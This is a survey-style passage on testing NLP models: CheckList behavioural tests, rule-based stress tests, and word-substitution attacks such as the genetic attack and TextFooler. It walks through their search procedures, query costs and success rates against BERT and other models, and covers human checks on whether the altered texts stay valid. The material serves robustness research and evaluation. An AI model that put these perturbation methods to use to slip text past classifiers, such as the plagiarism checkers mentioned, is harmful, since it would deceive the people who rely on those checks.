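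The tester fills in a grid. Each row is a capability, such as vocabulary, negation, the order of events, or understanding who did what to whom. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten as a starting point. The columns are three types of test:

- A **minimum functionality test** is a set of simple texts with known answers. A sentiment classifier should label "The food is not poor" positive or neutral.
- An **invariance test** alters a text in a way that should not affect the answer. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet about an airline should leave its sentiment unchanged.
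- A **directional expectation test** alters a text in a way that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

Invariance and directional tests compare a model's answers before and after a change, so they work on unlabelled texts. In the sentiment tests, Ribeiro and colleagues counted an invariance failure only if the label changed and the model's probability moved by more than 0.1, to avoid counting tiny fluctuations.

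Templates produce the texts in bulk. The template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}" has three slots, and the program generates every combination of their entries. Four negations, five positive verbs and ten things would give 200 sentences, including "I didn't love the flight". A language model can supply entries. RoBERTa filled the blank in "I really ___ the flight" with "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which the tester then sorts into positive and negative lists.

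Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold in November 2019, and got similar results when they repeated the tests in April 2020. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa after training them on film reviews. The table gives failure rates for some of the tests.

| Change or skill tested | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
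| Swap two neighbouring letters | "thanks" becomes "thakns" | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| Change a place name | "Cuba" becomes "Canada" | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Add a negative phrase | "You are lame." | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| Opinion that has changed | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 11.0% |
| Negated criticism | "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 2.6% |
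| Negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 7.2% |

Ordinary test data had hidden some of these failures. About 18% of the film reviews used for validation contained a negation, and BERT classified 91.5% of those correctly, but it failed on 84.8% of the template sentences with a negation at the end. A long review usually contains other clues to its sentiment, while a short template sentence has few besides the negation.

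Failure rates from templates can mislead, however. Two hundred sentences from one template are nearly identical, so a model that misreads the pattern tends to fail on almost all of them. A 100% failure rate shows a consistent error on that pattern, but not how often customers write such sentences. Some failures also have a trivial cause. BERT failed 94.6% of a test with plainly neutral sentences because its training data had only positive and negative labels.

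The same method exposed biases in reading comprehension. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a larger BERT model texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When they swapped the names so that the man was the doctor, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. The bias reversed when they replaced "doctor" with "secretary".

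### Whether the grid helps people find bugs

Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList on two groups of users. The first was the Microsoft team behind the sentiment service in the table, which already had tests for negation and added other tests whenever customers reported bugs. In a session of about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 tests and had time to run about 20. They found many previously unknown bugs, which they planned to fix in the next version.

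In the second study, a controlled experiment, eighteen people with NLP experience, eight from industry and ten from academia, had two hours to test a BERT model that decides whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. One group of six got no further help, another got short descriptions of the capabilities, and the third got both the descriptions and the template tools. A bug counted if the participant rated its severity at least 3 on a scale of 1 to 5.

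| Average per participant | No help | Capabilities only | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Texts per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

With the full set of tools, participants wrote 2.3 times as many tests and found 2.8 times as many bugs as those without help. Most of the gain in bugs came from the list of capabilities, which raised the average number found by 3.3. The templates, which generate sentences in bulk, made each test about 40 times larger and added another 0.7 bugs, but with six people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

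Participants rated their own bugs, which could have inflated the totals, but the totals were nearly the same when another person rated the bugs again. The study compared CheckList with unaided testing, so it doesn't show whether CheckList finds more bugs than a trial-and-error attack.

### What rules do better than search

The best argument for hand-written rules is that they link each failure to a specific type of input. If a classifier fails when a negation comes at the end of a sentence, the developer knows what kind of training data to add. When an attack causes a failure by changing "perfect" to "spotless", someone still has to work out whether the problem is that word, rare synonyms in general, or something else.

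Rules also make fair comparisons easier because every model gets the same texts, while an attack usually finds different texts for each model. Other researchers can rerun the tests years later, as *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) did with a newer type of neural network. They can also adapt the tests to another language. *ESNLIR* (2025), a Spanish NLI dataset, adapts four of the rules by Naik and colleagues. For example, it adds "y verdadero es verdadero" where the English test adds "and true is true".

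The third advantage is that a rule can require the answer to change. The attacks described so far assume that the correct answer stays the same, so they cannot catch a model that fails to react when it should. If a classifier ignores the word "not", inserting "not" will never change its answer, and a test that checks only for stability would make it look robust.

CheckList's directional tests check whether a model's answer changes as it should when the input changes. In the Quora task, changing "England" to "Turkey" in only one of two matching questions means they are no longer duplicates. When Ribeiro and colleagues changed a name in one question, BERT still classified the pair as duplicates 35.1% of the time. A trial-and-error attack could also search for such cases, but only after someone had specified how each change should affect the answer.

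Recent language models still make this kind of error. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" The models repeated the answer to the question without "not", here "Madrid", in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. In the test by Naik and colleagues, the added "not" should make no difference, while here it should change the answer. A model needs to pass both tests, because it could pass the first by always ignoring negation and the second by always reacting to it.

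### What the authors of the rules miss

Rules reveal only the failures that somebody thought to look for. The Microsoft team tested things that Ribeiro and colleagues had not considered, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and the implied complaint in "I wish it was good". Participants in the controlled experiment also came up with new tests. Each extra group found gaps in the list, and there is no reason to think that the last group found them all. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly note that the commercial services could still be unfair even though they passed simple fairness tests with sentences such as "I am a black woman".

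Failures that involve several capabilities at once are especially easy to miss. *AutoTestForge* (2025) criticises CheckList because its templates are complicated to design and rarely capture how capabilities interact. A classifier may handle typos and negation separately but fail on a misspelt negation. Ten capabilities give 45 possible pairs and 120 groups of three, far more than most people would write templates for. Some newer tools use language models to help write the tests, and others derive rules from the results of a search.

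A search can also use hand-written rules. TextAttack includes an attack based on five of CheckList's invariance rules, which expand contractions, form contractions, and change names, numbers and places. A greedy search adds these changes one at a time until the label flips or no permitted change is left. A constraint prevents the attack from altering the same word twice. Without this constraint, the attack could get stuck in an endless loop, with one rule expanding "don't" to "do not" and another contracting it again.

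A trial-and-error search can find combinations of changes that make a model fail even when each change is harmless alone, but its success rate doesn't show which rule caused a failure. As with rule-based tests, the changes also have to suit the task. Changing a number rarely affects the sentiment of a tweet, but it can change the correct answer for an NLI pair about 350 pounds of cement.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) put texts from both methods in one benchmark, *Adversarial GLUE*. They made the trial-and-error texts by attacking BERT and RoBERTa models, then kept only those that fooled all their target models and passed human checks. The rule-based texts did not have to fool any model to be included. The table gives the accuracy of four models on both kinds of text.

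| Model | Synonyms found by search | Typos found by search | Numerical reasoning rules | CheckList negation and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 42.0% | 32.0% | 23.2% | 16.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.5% | 57.2% | 28.4% | 37.8% |
| T5-large | 60.0% | 67.9% | 23.2% | 69.0% |
| DeBERTa-large | 65.1% | 74.9% | 52.1% | 45.1% |

These models usually did worse on the rule-based texts than on the texts found by search, even though nobody had selected the rule-based texts for fooling a model. The comparison between the methods is not fair, because the columns cover different mixes of tasks and Wang and colleagues chose rules that test difficult skills. But it does show that a search limited to synonyms and typos can miss serious weaknesses, such as an inability to compare two numbers, which no sequence of synonym swaps will test.

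The benchmark also filtered the searched texts but not the rule-based ones. Around 90% of the searched texts failed the filters, mostly because they didn't fool the other target models or changed too many words, and partly because human raters disagreed about the answer or gave a different one. Wang and colleagues exempted the rule-based texts because they considered the answers already reliable. That is reasonable for "and true is true", but not necessarily for other rules.

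### Newer models on the old tests

The 2018 models failed most of the stress tests, but large language models now pass most of them. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025) gave five models eight solved examples from SNLI, an older NLI dataset, and then tested the models on new SNLI pairs and on the tests by Naik and colleagues.

| Model | SNLI | Stress tests |
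|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0% | 78.3% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 89.8% | 84.3% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 87.2% | 80.5% |
| Phi-4-14B | 85.5% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 59.6% | 66.0% |

Four of the models scored 5 to 13 points lower on the stress tests than on SNLI, and the fifth scored higher. These differences don't isolate the effect of the rules, because most of the stress tests come from MultiNLI and the solved examples came from SNLI. A cleaner comparison would use the same MultiNLI pairs with and without the changes. Reporting a single score for each model also loses the main benefit of the original design, because it doesn't show whether GPT-4o struggled with numbers, negation or typos.

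Part of the gap may come from how the models were prompted. When Honda and Oka had GPT-4o write an argument for each of the three possible answers before choosing one, its score on the stress tests rose to 82.4%, while its SNLI score stayed about the same. Newer models have since surpassed all five, so these figures probably understate how current models would score on the tests.

Later researchers have reused CheckList too. In *Test It Before You Trust It*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) adapted its capabilities to test large language models on 50 chat messages and 50 yes-or-no questions. On the chat messages, GPT-4o passed 84% to 88% of the tests and Gemini-2.0-Flash passed 74% to 90%. With 50 messages, a pass rate of 86% has a standard error of about five points, so small differences between capabilities could easily be due to chance.

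One of their rules also shows how a hand-written test can go wrong. The negation test's formula requires the model's answer to reverse, but the example changes "would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" to ask whether it would be "not uncommon", which means nearly the same thing. A model that correctly answers "no" to both questions would fail the test if the tester applied the formula literally.

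## Word substitution by trial and error: the genetic attack, TextFooler and a comparison of search methods

A word-substitution attack tries many synonyms and uses the model's confidence scores to see which ones do damage. Because it doesn't start from a guess about where the model is weak, as a hand-written rule does, it can find changes that few testers would think to write into a rule, such as replacing "perfect" with "spotless".

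Two early word-substitution attacks, a genetic algorithm from 2018 and TextFooler from 2019, became standard points of comparison. Both made accurate classifiers fail on most texts by changing a minority of the words. In 2020, Yoo and colleagues compared search methods under equal conditions and found that the choice of permitted substitutes affected success more than the choice of search method, though papers introducing such attacks had often presented the search method as their main contribution.

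### Where the substitutes come from

Both attacks look for synonyms in a table of word vectors, which represents each word as a list of numbers. The usual table is GloVe, which gives similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. Opposites also appear in similar contexts, so GloVe places "fast" close to "slow" and "east" close to "west". The attacks therefore use counter-fitted GloVe, a corrected version that moves synonyms closer together and other related words further apart.

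Even with the correction, an attack may pick a synonym for the wrong meaning of a word because, as Roth and colleagues point out, the table gives each word a single position no matter how many meanings it has. TextFooler, for example, changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other".

Other attacks take substitutes from hand-compiled databases such as WordNet, which lists synonyms, and HowNet, which describes words by basic units of meaning called sememes. With HowNet, an attack can swap words whose sememes match. Some newer attacks hide the word and use a language model to fill the gap.

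### The genetic attack

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) introduced an attack that imitates natural selection. It keeps a population of 60 altered versions of a text and breeds new versions from the most damaging ones. The attacker needs the model's confidence scores but not its parameters.

The attack relies on a basic step that changes one word:

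1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours in the table and skipping common articles and prepositions.
2. Take its eight nearest neighbours and discard any that are too far away.
3. Use a language model to rank the remaining words by how well they fit the surrounding text, and keep the best four.
4. Run the target model with each of the four in place, and keep the one that gives the highest confidence in the wrong label that the attacker wants.

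The attack creates the first generation by applying this step to the original text 60 times. The fitness of each version is the model's confidence in the wrong label. If the model assigns that label to the fittest version, the attack has succeeded.

Otherwise the attack copies the fittest version into the next generation unchanged and fills the other 59 places with children. It draws two parents for each child, and the chance of drawing version i is

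fᵢ / (f₁ + f₂ + … + f₆₀),

where fᵢ is its fitness. A version with a fitness of 0.4 is four times as likely to become a parent as one with 0.1. The child takes each word from either parent with equal probability, a procedure called crossover, and then the basic step changes one more word. The attack gives up after 20 generations.

Crossover lets the search combine changes that it found separately. If one version of a review contains "horrific" and another contains "youngsters", their child can inherit both. In one film review, the attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying" in three places, "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters". The classifier had labelled the original review negative with 78.0% confidence, and it labelled the altered version positive with 59.8% confidence.

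Alzantot and colleagues attacked an LSTM that correctly classified 90% of IMDB film reviews. On 1,000 reviews that the model had got right, the attack succeeded 97% of the time and changed an average of 14.7% of the words, with a limit of 20%. They also attacked a natural language inference model on 500 pairs from SNLI, changing only the hypothesis. This attack succeeded on 70% of the pairs and changed 23% of the words. Hypotheses averaged nine words and the limit was 25%, so the attack could usually change only two words.

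They also repeated the basic step on a single text, without breeding, to check whether the population helped. This succeeded on only 52% of the reviews and changed 19% of the words. The comparison supports breeding over a simpler search that picks words at random, but it doesn't show whether a search that first worked out which words matter would do just as well.

The paper reports running times instead of query counts. On one graphics card, a successful attack takes 43.5 seconds for a review and 5 seconds for an NLI pair. The paper's settings imply an upper limit of about 5,000 queries, provided that the program reuses scores it has already computed. The first generation needs up to 60 × 4 = 240 queries, and each of the 20 later generations needs up to 59 × 4 = 236.

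### TextFooler

In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) replaced the population with a single pass through the text. Their attack, TextFooler, uses the search from the film review example. It ranks the words by deleting each in turn, then tries substitutes for one word after another.

If X is the text, Y the correct label and F_Y the model's confidence in that label, the importance of the word w is

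I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w).

If deleting a word is enough to change the model's answer, the formula also adds the rise in confidence in the new label, which ranks the word higher. This procedure is called word importance ranking. TextFooler then drops function words such as "the" from the list, because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar.

TextFooler starts with the most important word and collects up to 50 synonyms whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.7 to the original word's vector. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with a score of 1 for identical directions. TextFooler then removes synonyms that have a different part of speech or that change the whole sentence too much, as measured by a second model, the Universal Sentence Encoder. It runs the target model on the sentence with each remaining synonym swapped in.

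If any synonyms change the model's answer, TextFooler keeps the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. If none does, it finds the synonym that most lowers the model's confidence in its original answer, keeps it if the confidence is lower than with the current text, and moves on to the next word.

### A six-word review, step by step

Take the review "The acting is brilliant and moving", which a classifier labels positive with a confidence of 0.95. All scores and substitutes in this example are invented. TextFooler runs the model once on the original and once with each word deleted:

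| Deleted word | Confidence in "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| acting | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| brilliant | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| and | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| moving | 0.82 | 0.13 |

After dropping "the", "is" and "and", the attack has its order: "brilliant", "moving", "acting".

Suppose three substitutes for "brilliant" pass the filters. The confidence is 0.91 with "splendid", 0.84 with "dazzling" and 0.66 with "bright". All three are above 0.5, so the answer is still "positive". The attack keeps "bright" and continues with "The acting is bright and moving".

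For "moving", it tries "touching" (0.59), "emotional" (0.44) and "affecting" (0.38). The last two change the answer to "negative". "Affecting" lowers the confidence more, but the sentence encoder rates the "emotional" version as closer to the original, so the attack returns "The acting is bright and emotional". It has used 13 queries: one for the original, six for the deletions and six for the substitutes.

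Because TextFooler replaces words one at a time in a set order, it can miss a smaller change that would also fool the model. Suppose that "The acting is brilliant and affecting", with only one word changed, would have scored 0.48 and fooled the model. TextFooler never tests this sentence, because it replaces "brilliant" with "bright" before it tests substitutes for "moving". A plain greedy search would have found it, because it compares every possible single-word change before choosing one.

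### What TextFooler did to BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset. The table gives their results for BERT, which was then among the strongest language models.

| Texts | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI pairs | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
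| News topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Real and fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text, at about five to eight per word. The 19.3% accuracy on the last dataset combines very different results for its two labels. The attack could easily make the model classify a real article as fake, but had much more trouble making a fake article pass as real.

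Older networks did even worse than BERT. An LSTM's accuracy on IMDB reviews fell from 89.8% to 0.3% after TextFooler changed 5.1% of the words. Jin and colleagues compared this with the genetic attack's published figures, 97.0% success with 14.7% of words changed, and concluded that TextFooler succeeded more often and changed fewer words.

But the two attacks differed in more than their search methods. TextFooler could consider 50 synonyms for each word instead of eight, and the attacks used different filters, as Yoo and colleagues later objected. Alzantot and colleagues had also cut their reviews to 100 words. In a review of that length, 14.7% is about 15 words, while 5.1% of a 215-word review is about 11, so the attacks differed less in the number of words changed than in the percentage.

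### Using the altered texts again

The texts that an attack finds are of limited use for testing other models, because many fool only the model it searched against. When Jin and colleagues ran their altered IMDB reviews on other models, those models still classified 75% to 90% correctly. More of the altered SNLI pairs fooled other models, which classified 49% to 68% of them correctly.

Training on the altered texts gave little protection either. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 of them to their training data. The resulting model classified nearly all of them correctly but was no harder to attack on new reviews. Jin and colleagues had slightly better results with BERT. Its accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on short film reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI, and the attack had to change somewhat more words.

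### Comparing searches on equal terms

Yoo and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of the search from the effect of everything else. They fixed the transformation and the constraints, changed only the search method, and let each search run without a limit on queries. They did this for three search spaces:

- **GloVe:** synonyms from the counter-fitted table, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word. A second measure, BERTScore, also had to rate the altered text at least 0.9 similar to the original.
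- **HowNet:** substitutes from the HowNet database, with the same BERTScore limit but no limit on the similarity of single words.
- **WordNet:** synonyms from WordNet, with a limit of 0.9 on the similarity given by the Universal Sentence Encoder.

In all three, a substitute had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and the search could not replace function words or change any word twice.

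They tested five kinds of search. Ranked greedy search works like TextFooler's, except that it always keeps the substitute that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label. They tried several ways of ranking the words, with random order as a control. Plain greedy search tries every substitute for every word, keeps the best single change, and repeats. Beam search does the same but keeps the best b texts after each round instead of one, so it can recover from a poor first choice.

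The genetic search follows Alzantot and colleagues. The last method, particle swarm optimisation, comes from *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019). It also keeps a population of 60 texts for up to 20 rounds. In each round, it generates every possible one-word change to each text and samples one. It then mixes the text with the best earlier version of that population member and with the best version so far in the whole population.

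### What each search costs

Yoo and colleagues give formulas for how the number of queries grows, leaving out constant factors and smaller terms. In these formulas, W is the number of words in the text, T the largest number of substitutes for any word, b the beam width, p the population size and g the number of rounds. The last two columns apply the formulas to texts of 20 and 150 words, with T = 10, b = 8, p = 60 and g = 20.

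| Search method | Growth in queries | 20 words | 150 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked greedy | W × T | 200 | 1,500 |
| Greedy | W² × T | 4,000 | 225,000 |
| Beam search | b × W² × T | 32,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Genetic | g × p × T | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Particle swarm | g × p × W × T | 240,000 | 1,800,000 |

For a text of W words with T substitutes each, ranked greedy search goes through the words once and tries each word's substitutes. Greedy search tries all W × T changes in every round and may need as many as W rounds, so it can try up to W² × T changes in total. The genetic search changes one random word in each member of the population per round, so the number of changes it tries does not depend on the length of the text. Particle swarm search considers all the words of every member.

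These figures are worst cases. Most searches that succeed stop long before reaching them, and constraints remove many of the substitutes. The formulas mainly show which searches become impractical on long texts. Doubling the length of a text doubles the worst-case number of queries for a ranked search but quadruples it for a greedy or beam search.

### Search method against search space

Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on three datasets and an LSTM on two, with three search spaces for each pairing, for a total of 15 combinations. The table shows part of the results for BERT on Yelp reviews. The query counts are averages over successful attacks only, so they exclude the queries each method made on texts where it failed.

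| Search method | Success with GloVe | Queries with GloVe | Success with WordNet | Success with HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% | 61 | 53.9% | 72.3% |
| Ranked by deletion | 33.7% | 189 | 54.3% | 91.9% |
| Genetic | 37.6% | 5,098 | 62.1% | 89.3% |
| Greedy | 39.5% | 810 | 63.2% | 93.2% |
| Beam search, b = 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 | 67.3% | 95.6% |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 74.9% | 96.6% |

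Search methods that use more queries succeed more often, but the number of queries grows much faster than the success rate. Moving from deletion ranking to greedy search raises the success rate by 5.8 points and takes about four times as many queries. Moving from greedy to particle swarm search adds another 7.7 points and takes 25 times as many.

Changing the search space has a much larger effect than changing the search method. With GloVe substitutes, the best and worst searches are 17.3 points apart. Replacing GloVe with HowNet raises greedy search from 39.5% to 93.2%, a gain of 53.7 points, and every other search in the table gains at least 42 points. Random order with HowNet substitutes also beats particle swarm search with GloVe substitutes by 25 points, using 279 queries instead of 20,279.

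Before the attack starts, people choose where the substitute words come from and set the filter thresholds. These choices are effectively hand-written rules, and they largely determine the success rate. The rate therefore measures the model and the rules together, so a reader who sees that BERT failed on 93.2% of Yelp reviews needs to know which words the attack could use before drawing any conclusion about BERT.

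The same effect appears between TextFooler's own results and those of Yoo and colleagues. On Yelp, TextFooler's drop in accuracy from 97.0% to 6.6% corresponds to a success rate of 93.2%, since 1 − 6.6/97.0 = 0.932. Yoo and colleagues measured 33.7% with the same ranking method and the same kind of word vectors. On short film reviews, the success rates were 86.6% for TextFooler and 17.0% for Yoo and colleagues. The two teams attacked different copies of BERT, but the main reason for the gap is probably the minimum word similarity, which was 0.7 for TextFooler and 0.9 for Yoo and colleagues.

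A looser limit also allows more substitutions that change the meaning, so a higher success rate may partly come from texts whose correct answer has changed.

The search method still matters in some cases. On short film reviews with HowNet substitutes, deletion ranking succeeded on 53.6% of texts and greedy search on 78.6%. The choice of search matters more there than on Yelp with GloVe, perhaps because a short text has few words to replace while HowNet offers many substitutes for each.

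### Why a strict filter hides the value of search

Berger, Riezler and colleagues set out to design a better search and found that it hardly helped. In *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021), they explained part of this result by counting how many substitutes the limit of 0.9 leaves in the GloVe table, which has 65,713 words. The average word has only 0.72 permitted neighbours. Words with at least one neighbour have 2.63 on average, which implies that only about 27% of the words have any substitute. The other constraints reduce the number of substitutes further.

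When there are so few options, a sophisticated search can gain little over a simple one. On short film reviews, Berger and colleagues found that picking words and substitutes at random succeeded on 11.5% of texts with about 5 queries, while greedy search succeeded on 20.6% with 35. A variant that kept sampling at random succeeded on 17.3% with 15 queries, a slightly higher rate than deletion ranking achieved with 30.

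They then removed the constraints and let each attack use the 50 nearest neighbours of every word. Greedy search's success rate rose from 20.6% to 100%, and every other established search reached at least 99.6%. Repeated random sampling reached 98.7% with about 16 queries. The substitutes still came from the same table, so this test isolates the effect of the constraints better than the comparison between GloVe and HowNet, which also changes the source of the words.

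Berger and colleagues concluded that the constraints in these benchmarks are too strict and the models too easy to fool for meaningful research on search methods. Almost every search fails under strict constraints and succeeds without them.

### Better searches make smaller changes

Attacks with similar success rates can change very different amounts of text. Without constraints, random sampling and greedy search had almost the same success rate on short film reviews, but random sampling changed 37.5% of the words and greedy search only 9.2%. A wrong prediction is weaker evidence of a flaw in the model when more than a third of a review's words have been replaced than when only two have.

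Yoo and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared only texts on which every search succeeded. For BERT on Yelp with GloVe substitutes, random order changed 8.2% of the words, deletion ranking 6.9%, the genetic search 5.1%, greedy search 3.4% and a beam of eight 3.2%. Greedy search needed about half as many changes as deletion ranking. It can choose the best change anywhere in the text, while a ranked search must take the words in a fixed order, as in the invented example.

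This also helps explain why two studies seem to disagree about word importance ranking. When Jin and colleagues replaced TextFooler's ranking with a random order, BERT's accuracy under attack on short film reviews rose from 11.5% to 68.3%, which suggests that the ranking is essential. But Yoo and colleagues, using GloVe substitutes on the same kind of reviews, found that attacks succeeded on 17.6% of reviews with random order and 17.0% with deletion ranking.

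The two experiments tested different things. Jin and colleagues kept the share of changed words the same, so an attack that used its changes on unimportant words had few left for the important ones. Yoo and colleagues let the search continue through the whole text. Their strict filter also left few substitutes, which makes the search order matter less. With HowNet substitutes on Yelp, ranking raised the success rate from 72.3% to 91.9%.

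### The genetic search against beam search

In the comparison, the genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search with a width of eight in 11 of the 15 combinations and had a higher success rate in only one. On Yelp with GloVe substitutes, it used slightly fewer queries than beam search, but its success rate was 5.1 percentage points lower. Plain greedy search also had a higher success rate there than the genetic algorithm, with less than a sixth of the queries.

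One likely reason is that the genetic search chooses which word to change mostly at random. It favours words with many synonyms, but the model's answer may not depend on those words. Breeding from the fittest texts corrects for this only gradually. Alzantot and colleagues had shown that breeding from a population works better than making repeated random changes. The later result is compatible with theirs, and shows that a simpler search that compares all the words directly works better still.

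### Choosing a search for a given budget

Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of one or two sentences and ranked greedy search for longer ones. On very short texts, ranking can waste queries, because it takes one query per word before the attack tries any substitutes. For BERT on SNLI with GloVe substitutes, deletion ranking took 22 queries on average, compared with 7 for greedy search and 18 for beam search with a width of eight. All three had success rates between 18.5% and 20.1%.

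The number of queries allowed also affects how strong an attack appears. In 2026, Guo and colleagues ran TextFooler on BERT with fixed query limits. On short film reviews, it succeeded on 13.7% of texts with 50 queries, 51.9% with 100 and 73.2% with 150. On Yelp reviews, its success rate rose from 32.2% with 200 queries to 80.1% with 600. Researchers introducing a new attack can therefore make TextFooler look weak or strong by choosing a different limit.

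In the same test, attacks that see only the model's label succeeded on 90.7% of the short reviews with 50 queries, far more than TextFooler, even though they have less information. Here too, much of the difference probably comes from the constraints. These attacks begin by replacing random words with synonyms until the label changes, and at that stage they check only the part of speech, whereas TextFooler also filters on sentence similarity. They then use the remaining queries to bring the text closer to the original. After 50 queries, their successful texts still differed from the originals in 14% to 31% of the words, depending on the attack, compared with 11.4% for TextFooler.

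### New attacks, old comparisons

TextAttack now includes more than 20 published attacks, many of which combine deletion ranking or a similar method with a different source of substitutes. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) used the library to attack large language models, guided by the probability each model assigned to each answer option. But researchers still change the search method and the search space together.

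*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) compares a new genetic attack, GAversary, with two earlier attacks, BAE and A2T. The table gives the results for BERT on short film reviews, which it classified with 84.2% accuracy before the attacks.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
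| A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 |
| BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 |
| GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 |

Singh and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the genetic algorithm's ability to explore more combinations, and they acknowledge that it changes more words. But GAversary has no constraint on part of speech or similarity of meaning. According to TextAttack's documentation, BAE requires a minimum sentence similarity, and A2T adds limits on the part of speech, the distance between words and the share of words changed. GAversary could therefore use texts that the other two attacks had to reject. In some of these texts it replaced "the" with "per", although it was designed to leave function words alone.

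The experiment cannot show whether GAversary did better because of its search or its looser rules. Testing this would require running the genetic algorithm with BAE's substitutes and constraints, and a beam search with GAversary's.

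## Human checks of perturbations that fooled the model

Loose constraints let an attack use texts whose correct answer has changed. The search tends to collect such texts because the attack counts every change in the model's answer as a success. For example, a substitution that reverses the meaning of a review usually changes the model's answer.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) gives an example from TextFooler's attack on BERT. In the original review, the makers of a film "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative. Many human readers would also have judged the altered review negative.

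### Why a search collects invalid texts

Suppose an attack tries 1,000 altered reviews, and 50 of them (5%) are invalid because a substitution has reversed the sentiment. The classifier correctly changes its answer on 40 of these 50. It wrongly changes its answer on 2% of the 950 valid reviews, which is 19. The attack keeps all 59 reviews that changed the answer, and 40 of them (68%) are invalid.

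In general, let q be the share of candidates that are invalid, a the chance that the model changes its answer on an invalid candidate, and p the chance that it does so on a valid one. The share of invalid texts among those the attack keeps is

qa / (qa + (1 − q)p).

The share of kept texts that are invalid rises as the classifier gets better. If the classifier fails on only 0.5% of the valid texts, 89% of the kept texts are invalid.

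A stress test with the same 1,000 texts would be distorted much less. It would report a failure rate of 5.9% instead of the true 2%, and with 5% of texts invalid, the error can't exceed about five points. That limit doesn't apply to an attack that tries many candidates on each review. With 50 candidates per review and invalid ones spread at random, the chance that a review has at least one invalid candidate is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. A classifier that never fails on a valid text would therefore appear to fail on 92% of reviews.

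Guided search adds to the problem because it keeps and builds on substitutes that lower the model's confidence, including those that only weaken the praise in a positive review.

### Four constraints and what people thought of the texts

Morris and colleagues, some of whom also worked on TextAttack, wanted a common standard for what counts as a successful attack. They sorted the possible requirements into four kinds and illustrated them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

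- **Meaning.** Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks this constraint.
- **Grammar.** "Shall I compares thee" breaks this one, although the meaning survives.
- **Overlap.** The altered text must share most of its characters with the original, which rules out heavy misspelling.
- **Non-suspicion.** A reader should not suspect that someone has altered the text. "Am I gonna compare thee" fails, because Shakespeare never used "gonna".

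Which of these criteria matter depends on the attacker's purpose. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs good grammar, while someone sharing an illegal copy of a book doesn't mind if readers notice changes. A change that keeps the meaning can still change the correct answer. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, replacing "why" with "wherefore" does this.

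Morris and colleagues then tested texts produced by TextFooler and the genetic attack. Jin and colleagues had described TextFooler's output as preserving meaning, grammar and the labels people give. Earlier surveys often asked people how similar two texts were, but people may call two long texts similar when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. Morris and colleagues instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of at least 4. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70.

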